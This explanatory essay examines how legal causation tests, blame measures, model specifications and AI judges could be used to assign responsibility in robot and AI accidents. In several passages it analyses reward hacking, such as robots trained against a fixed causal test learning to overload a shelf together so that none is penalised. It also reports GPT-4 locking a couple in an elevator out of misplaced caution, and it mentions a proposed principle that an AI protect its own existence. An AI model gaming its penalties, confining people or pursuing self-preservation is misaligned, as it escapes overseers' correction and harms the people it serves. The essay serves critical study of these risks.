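| Doctrine | Inputs | What a program can decide | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Trace, written duties | Whether the conduct violated a duty | The duties |
| But-for test | Trace, causal model, baseline | Whether the harm disappears in the re-run | The model, the baseline and its starting time, and the description of the harm |
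| NESS test | Trace, causal model | Whether the act was needed in a sufficient set | Variables that distinguish real causes from preempted ones |
| Substantial-factor test | A measure of contribution | Whether the contribution exceeds a threshold | The measure and the threshold |
| Foreseeability test | Risk estimates from before the act | Whether the risk was high enough | Whose knowledge counts, the kind of harm and the threshold |
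| Scope-of-risk test | The harm, a list of risks for the rule | Whether the harm matches the list | The list, and a decision on unlisted harms |
| Thin-skull rule | The first injury and its consequences | Whether the first injury qualifies | Which conditions existed beforehand |
| Superseding cause | Later acts, people's knowledge and motives | The order of events and whether the later act mattered | Findings about minds, and what counts as normal |
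| Burden of proof | Probability that the breach mattered | Which side wins | The probability and the threshold |
| Year-and-a-day rule | Two dates | The whole question | The time limit |
| Precedent | Earlier cases with reasons | Which cases share recorded features | Which differences matter |

The year-and-a-day rule is the only one of these tests that a program can apply without settling further questions, because how the victim died was irrelevant under the rule. A program can also apply the but-for and NESS tests to many accidents if it has a good model. The test for superseding causes is the least promising, because a trace contains little about what people knew or wanted.

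The wording of the duties has a large effect on the verdict, even though breach looks easy to check in the table. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty in their simulated cases and kept the causal facts fixed, 69.8% of the culpability findings changed. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it.

They also prove that, as long as careful conduct can still cause harm, no auditor that judges conduct from the record alone can both clear everyone who followed their duties and condemn every harmful error. Suppose a robot follows all its duties but misjudges the weight of a pallet, and a shelf collapses. If the auditor clears the robot, it lets through an error that caused the collapse, and if it condemns the robot, it condemns one that did all that the duties required. Writing better duties can reduce the number of such cases but cannot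 eliminate them.

A finding of causation alone is also open to abuse. Du and Chen prove that dishonest participants can make an innocent participant a genuine but-for cause. Du and Chen therefore call a participant culpable only if it committed a breach.

### Choosing before the accident

A court looks back at one accident, but a specification also has to guide the robot before anyone knows what will happen. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) use one causal model for both purposes. They assume that a good model for prediction is also good for explaining what happened. For example, a model might show that texting makes crashes more likely, and an investigator could then apply the same equations to the separate question of what happened on the evening when Alice was texting.

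If the robot is driving at 8 km/h instead of 6 when a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead of it, a court would find that speeding made no difference to whether it hit her. But the robot has to choose its speed before she appears. Suppose people who step out are equally likely to do so at any distance up to 10 metres. The robot will hit about 29 in every 100 of them at 8 km/h, and about 17 at 6. The 12 extra collisions are a good reason to slow down, even though the other 17 would happen at either speed.

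Halpern describes a measure of blame that suits choices made in advance. A person's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility, given what they knew or should have known. In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

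A robot could use expected responsibility in this way to compare its options, but someone would have to decide what the robot should know, as with foreseeability. A simpler specification would use expected harm and leave causation out of the robot's choices. That is probably better for avoiding accidents, since a robot that minimizes only its own expected responsibility has no reason to prevent a collision between two others.

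### Training against a fixed test

Mistakes in a specification become more serious if it also serves as a training signal. Suppose engineers penalize a robot only when it is a but-for cause of a collapse. If two robots each set down 600 kg at the same moment on a shelf that can hold 500 kg, neither is penalized, because the other's load alone would have collapsed the shelf. A robot that does this during training and isn't penalized becomes more likely to do it again, even if it has no plan to avoid blame.

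Replacing the test with Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't solve the problem. If n robots each put 300 kg on the shelf and any two loads would break it, each robot's degree is 1/(n − 1):

| Robots | Penalty for each | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 1/10 | 1.1 |

When more robots overload the shelf, each robot's penalty falls, and so does the total penalty. The measure scores each cause separately rather than dividing a fixed total. That may be reasonable for describing a past event, but using the score as a penalty gives robots an incentive to misbehave together.

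RSS could create a similar problem. In the single-lane version, a car may brake at any rate up to B without a reason, and a car behind that fails to respond properly is responsible for a resulting crash. If a company trained its cars only to avoid responsibility under RSS, the training would not favor gentle braking.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to approving cars by a list of test scenarios because developers may fit a system to the test. The same objection applies to a fixed causal test, and to their own model if developers train systems against it.

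People exploit legal rules too. The railway in *Webb* tried to describe its carelessness as just dropping a single coal, but the judge could reject that description when he heard it. A training process, by contrast, can try millions of actions against a test that nobody is re-examining.

Engineers can use a similar search to find the mistakes before deployment. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes a learning agent that searches for dangerous driving situations, with the RSS distance as part of its reward. A team could train another agent to search for cases in which the causal test's result differs from people's judgments. People would still need to judge those cases, and the agent could miss loopholes that the deployed system later finds.

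### Does fixing the model settle the question?

An engineer could try to end these disputes by choosing one causal model before the robots start work. Nobody could then pick a baseline after the accident to suit one side. Halpern regards the dependence on a model as an advantage, because people then argue about which model describes the world better. They can have that argument calmly before anyone is hurt.

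But a choice made early can still be wrong. If the model omits the lamp or sets the wrong baseline, the program will repeat the mistake in every case, and its precise output may make the mistake harder to notice. Koopman and colleagues' criticism of "worst" values applies here too. The choice of baseline is hidden when the report gives only the verdict "speeding caused the collision" and leaves out the 6 km/h figure.

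A better method is to approve several reasonable models in advance and run the check with each. If they agree, the program returns the verdict. If they don't, it reports which assumption made the difference. Suppose the engineer accepts both 6 km/h and 5 km/h as reasonable speeds for the busy aisle. The verdict on a robot that was driving at 8 km/h depends on how far ahead the person stepped out:

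| Distance ahead | Baseline of 6 km/h | Baseline of 5 km/h | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.24 m | Collision anyway | Collision anyway | Speeding was not a cause |
| 1.24 to 1.72 m | Collision anyway | Robot stops in time | Depends on the proper speed |
| 1.72 to 2.91 m | Robot stops in time | Robot stops in time | Speeding was a cause |

Someone still has to decide which models are reasonable, and a long enough list would make almost every verdict disputed. With these two models, the verdict is disputed only for accidents in a band about half a metre wide. A program can decide the rest, and for accidents in the band, a person can consider whether the robot should have been driving at 5 km/h or 6.

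## What an AI specification has in place of courts

Whoever decides whether a robot should have been driving at 5 km/h or 6 is doing part of a judge's job, but without a judge's office, procedures or appeal courts. In 2018, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described this gap by comparing an AI system's goal to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what each side must do in every situation that could arise. The argument has three premises:

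1. Nobody can write a complete contract, or a complete goal for an AI system.
2. Contracts between people work anyway, because law and shared norms supply the missing terms.
3. A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, has no such support.

Suppose a warehouse pays a worker for each crate she delivers. Her contract doesn't cover walkways, but she knows not to block one, and a court would probably treat ordinary care as part of the job. A robot that earns one point per delivered crate gets the point even if the crate blocks a walkway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that researchers should try to build AI that fills such gaps the way people do, by drawing on culture and law.

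### Does the argument still hold?

Developers now write many of their goals in ordinary language in documents called constitutions or model specifications. These documents are still incomplete. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will halve IT costs. Twelve leading models responded in substantially different ways to more than 70,000 of the requests.

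Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. They used three models as judges, including o3, one of the five. All five broke the specification in 9.7% of the requests on which they disagreed most and 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least. Some of these failures came from principles that contradicted each other, so no answer could satisfy them all. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

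It also seems right that law and norms make human contracts workable, although norms probably contribute more. A warehouse worker deciding whether to put down a crate, for example, usually relies on norms rather than legal advice.

A reward function can draw on shared norms, so the claim that it has no such support needs revising. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticizes and rewrites its answers in light of a principle picked at random from a list. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and those judgments become the reward. The reward draws on shared norms because the judging model learned what "harm" means from an enormous amount of human writing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model little more than the principle of doing what is good for humanity.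 That model detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings. The principle contained almost no detail, so the model must have supplied the rest.

But a court also decides which of several reasonable readings will count. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which GPT-4 was told that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple then wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe, but later released them, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. Either decision is defensible as a reading of the law, but the setup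 gave the couple no way to challenge the reading that had trapped them.

### Three ways to use law

Researchers in a new field called legal alignment want AI systems to make more use of law. The survey by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describes three ways to do this:

- **Legal rules:** the system obeys the law that would apply to a person doing the same work. A coding agent building a website, for example, would check the licence before copying a picture.
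- **Legal methods:** the system interprets vague instructions as a judge might. If its instructions include "respect privacy" and someone asks it to identify the owners of anonymous accounts, it considers similar cases and the purpose of the instruction.
- **Legal structures:** developers copy relationships that the law already regulates. An assistant that handles a user's money would stay within the authority the user gave it and ask when the limits were unclear.

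Legal rules help most when they are specific, as a statutory speed limit is. A robot required to obey negligence law in general would still have to interpret "reasonable care" and "proximate cause", which lawmakers can leave vague because courts will apply them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law is often ambiguous, and they regard obeying it as a minimum standard.

Their main argument for using law is its legitimacy. In a democracy, legislatures and courts answer to the public in ways that a company writing its own specification does not. This is a good reason to make AI systems obey legal rules but a weaker reason to borrow legal methods, because a program does not gain a judge's authority by reasoning like one.

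### Interpretation rules

He and colleagues tested whether legal methods make models more consistent. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and asked five openly available models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. If a share p of the judges answers yes, their disagreement is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

D is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five judges gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

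For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that responses must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations. But unanimity is a demanding standard, since five judges who each had an independent 90% chance of answering yes would be unanimous only 59% of the time.

The first remedy was to tell every judge how to read the rule. He et al. adapted twelve strategies from legal practice, such as reading a text narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules over 5,000 conversations. Judges with no instructions disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. But the strategies didn't always help, and only a few reduced disagreement on the rule about humanity's benefit.

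The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that reduced disagreement when a single judge model applied all twelve strategies. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and similar cruelty became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. Average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

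However, the new wording turned a duty to speak against cruelty into a ban on supporting it, and almost any ordinary conversation satisfies the ban. A recipe for soup, for example, neither condones torture nor opposes it. The drafters may have wanted this, since a recipe doesn't need to condemn torture. But He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a match with the drafters' intentions. Judges would apply "do not cause injury to a person" far more consistently if an engineer changed it to "do not strike a person". They would all then agree that the robot in the dark aisle had complied, because it didn't strike the worker, who fell over a stationary crate.

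### How consistently models judge

Larger commercial models also disagree about the same text. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's complete specification to each of three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles.

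The voting rule also made a large difference. The 9.7% figure for requests on which all five OpenAI models failed was based on a majority vote of the three judges. It rose to 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

Human judges might do no better than models. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a test in which three people rated whether 60 responses complied with statements from OpenAI's specification. The model judges agreed with each rater at least as well, on average, as the other raters did. The sample was small and most of the responses complied, but the result suggests that better judges would not remove all the disagreement.

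Legal cases allow a harder test. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split, and asked each of three models 20 times who should win. They used the settings that should make a model repeat itself most reliably. Even so, the models sometimes changed sides:

| Model | Questions on which the answer changed | Agreement with the actual court |
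|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any. The model had weighed the arguments differently. Agreement with the court was bound to be limited because experienced judges disagreed on these cases. But a litigant would have reason to object if the winner depended on which of 20 identical runs the court used.

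Models can be very consistent when the rules are clearer. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. How sympathetic the defendant seemed had some influence on the judges but not on GPT-4o, which followed precedent closely.

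In a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran call it a strength that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also note that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, and they don't conclude that it was the better judge. For a robot's specification, the value of such departures depends on who makes them. A reviewer who notices that the rule "do not strike a person" doesn't cover the crate is useful, but a robot that decides for itself when its rules no longer apply could be dangerous.

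These are all older models, and newer ones may be steadier. The disagreements will probably persist longest in borderline cases. *LEXam* (2025), which used models to grade law exams, found the largest gaps between model and human grades where the human graders also disagreed. If the people who wrote a rule never decided whether "injury" includes a bruise, making models more capable won't reveal the answer.

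### Collections of cases

Caputo suggests that developers could use decided cases to specify what a principle means. People who disagree about fairness in general can often agree about a particular example. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) similarly argues that decided cases can give a general rule its meaning without requiring people to agree on the values behind it.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, worked out a way to build such a collection, using requests for legal advice as their example:

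1. They gathered 33 initial cases, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which of five types of response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a specific answer, and which facts would change their minds. For the game company, these included whether any users were children.
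3. GPT-4 wrote new versions of each case by varying those facts. In one version, the game's advertisers collect no data. In another, they collect it and share it with the company.
4. Members of the public rate each response for appropriateness and possible harm on a five-point scale, and can edit unclear cases.

An engineer could do the same with the crate. Safety experts might say that their answer depends on the lighting, the width of the walkway and whether the robot gave a warning, and a model could then write a version for each combination. This would record which differences matter, which New York's lawyers had to work out from decades of fire cases. It would also be much faster, because the engineer can ask about a crate before anyone trips, while American federal courts don't give opinions on hypothetical disputes and have to wait for someone to sue.

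The ratings are less informative than a court's judgment. An average of 3.4 out of 5 doesn't show whether everyone had mild doubts or two groups held opposite views, and it gives no reason that a later decision-maker could apply to a new case. Feng and colleagues describe a process but did not measure its effect on any model. According to Caputo's essay, nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model.

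### Substitutes for a court's functions

A specification would need more than cases to do what a court does. The table lists a possible substitute for each function:

| Function | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between causal models | A human panel approves several models in advance | The panel can't anticipate every accident |
| Breaking ties | A fixed default | Its mistakes all favour the same side |
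| Giving reasons | An AI judge writes an explanation | The explanation may not show how it reached the verdict |
| Correcting errors | A separate panel hears appeals | A trained model keeps what it learned from the error |
| Adding precedent | A log of rulings with reasons | Someone must decide which rulings bind |

A fixed default is better than chance for breaking ties because people can read it beforehand and object. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge, James Shull, who lost his post after tossing a coin to settle a custody question. An AI judge whose answer changes between identical runs is doing something similar, although it gives several paragraphs of argument for each answer.

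Those paragraphs are weaker evidence than they look. Kolt and colleagues think requiring AI systems to justify their decisions could help people oversee them, but warn that current methods for explaining a model's output are often unreliable. A reviewer can still check whether an explanation fits the trace and the approved causal models. If an AI judge writes that the robot would have stopped in time at 6 km/h, anyone can redo the calculation, but a statement that 6 km/h was a reasonable speed is much harder to check.

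Correcting a wrong ruling takes more work in AI training than in court. When an appeal court reverses a judgment, the loser no longer has to pay. But if a panel finds that an AI judge wrongly excused robots for blocking walkways in 10,000 training rulings, correcting the log doesn't affect how the robots behave. The developer has to find out what the robots learned from those rulings and retrain them. Appeals should therefore take place during training, on a sample of rulings that includes ones nobody has complained about.

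Several AI judges may also provide less of a check than the same number of independent judges. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each agreed with the court only slightly more than half the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed with each other on about 50% of the answers, but they agreed on 79%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side or that the models may have had similar training. In either case, a second AI judge would often repeat the first one's mistake.

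A human panel has a different problem with independence if the robot's manufacturer appoints and pays its members. The manufacturer benefits when the panel approves causal models in which the robots rarely count as causes. Fixed terms, published rulings and having a separate body choose the members would help, and courts have versions of all three.

Even an independent panel might lack legitimacy. The comparison with contracts is misleading here, because people who sign a contract have agreed to it, while the worker who tripped over the crate had no say in the robot's specification. In an Anthropic experiment with public participation, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a constitution, casting more than 38,000 votes. Caputo points out that the resulting 75 principles would also govern people who had voted against them. Participants also proposed principles that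 few people would want, such as requiring the AI to protect its own existence at all costs.

Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Judge Newsom sees some use for language models as evidence of how ordinary people use words, but doesn't want judges to ask ChatGPT the question they have to decide, such as whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping". Even the more limited use is disputed, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) urges caution about relying on models for legal interpretation. A program that used a language model to find the ordinary meaning of "cause" would face the same doubts.

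### Acting before anyone can rule

A court or panel can't rule in the fifth of a second the warehouse robot takes to react to an obstacle, so its ruling can only affect what robots do next time. Courts can accept such delays partly because they can order compensation, but money doesn't restore a life or an eye. A specification for dangerous machines therefore needs a rule for what to do while the answer is unclear.

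The obvious rule is that an AI agent should stop and ask its user. Yao includes this in a proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require an agent to check its limits, confirm important steps with the user, be open about what it doesn't know and keep a log that investigators can use. An agent that met this standard would have asked before committing its user to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos.

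Learned Hand's formula for negligence offers a way to decide when the robot should stop and ask, if the pause counts as the precaution and asking would prevent the harm. If a stop costs $2 in lost time and an injury costs $200,000, the robot should stop whenever the chance of injury is above 1 in 100,000. For harms that no payment can repair, the threshold could be so low that the robot would hardly ever move. If it asked a thousand times a day, its supervisor would probably start approving requests without reading them.

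"Stop" also needs a definition. GPT-4 kept the elevator doors shut because that seemed the cautious choice, which trapped two people. A robot that halts in a fire exit, or in front of a faster robot, can injure someone by staying there. The engineer has to specify a safe state for each situation, such as "pull over to the wall" or "open the doors", which means choosing another baseline before the accident.

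### Leaving the verdict to real courts

Developers could instead leave the causal verdict to existing courts and make sure the evidence is good, as Mukherjee and Chang suggest in their Operational Agency proposal. Current law treats an AI system as property, so nobody can sue it, and the people involved can each say it acted on its own. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool.

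Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it:

- The goals it pursued stand in for intent.
- The predictions it made stand in for foresight.
- Its safety measures stand in for the standard of care.

The court would then place these findings in a causal graph that links the AI systems to their developers, deployers and users, and use the graph to divide responsibility among those people and companies. In the copying example, it could ask whether the developer had built in a check for copyrighted sources and whether the deployer had switched that check off.

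This leaves the final decision to a court, which has the independence and authority that an AI judge lacks. A court can also order someone to pay, whereas a finding against a robot does not compensate anyone. Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to five kinds of case, from a vehicle collision to price-fixing by algorithms. But they did the analysis themselves, so the examples don't show whether two courts would draw the same graph.

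The graph is itself a causal model, so it can leave out something important, such as the burnt-out lamp in the warehouse. In court, the robot's owner would have a strong reason to point out the omission, and the judge could add the lamp before deciding. But the hearing would take place long after the worker broke her wrist, and until then the robots would have no ruling to guide where they put their crates.
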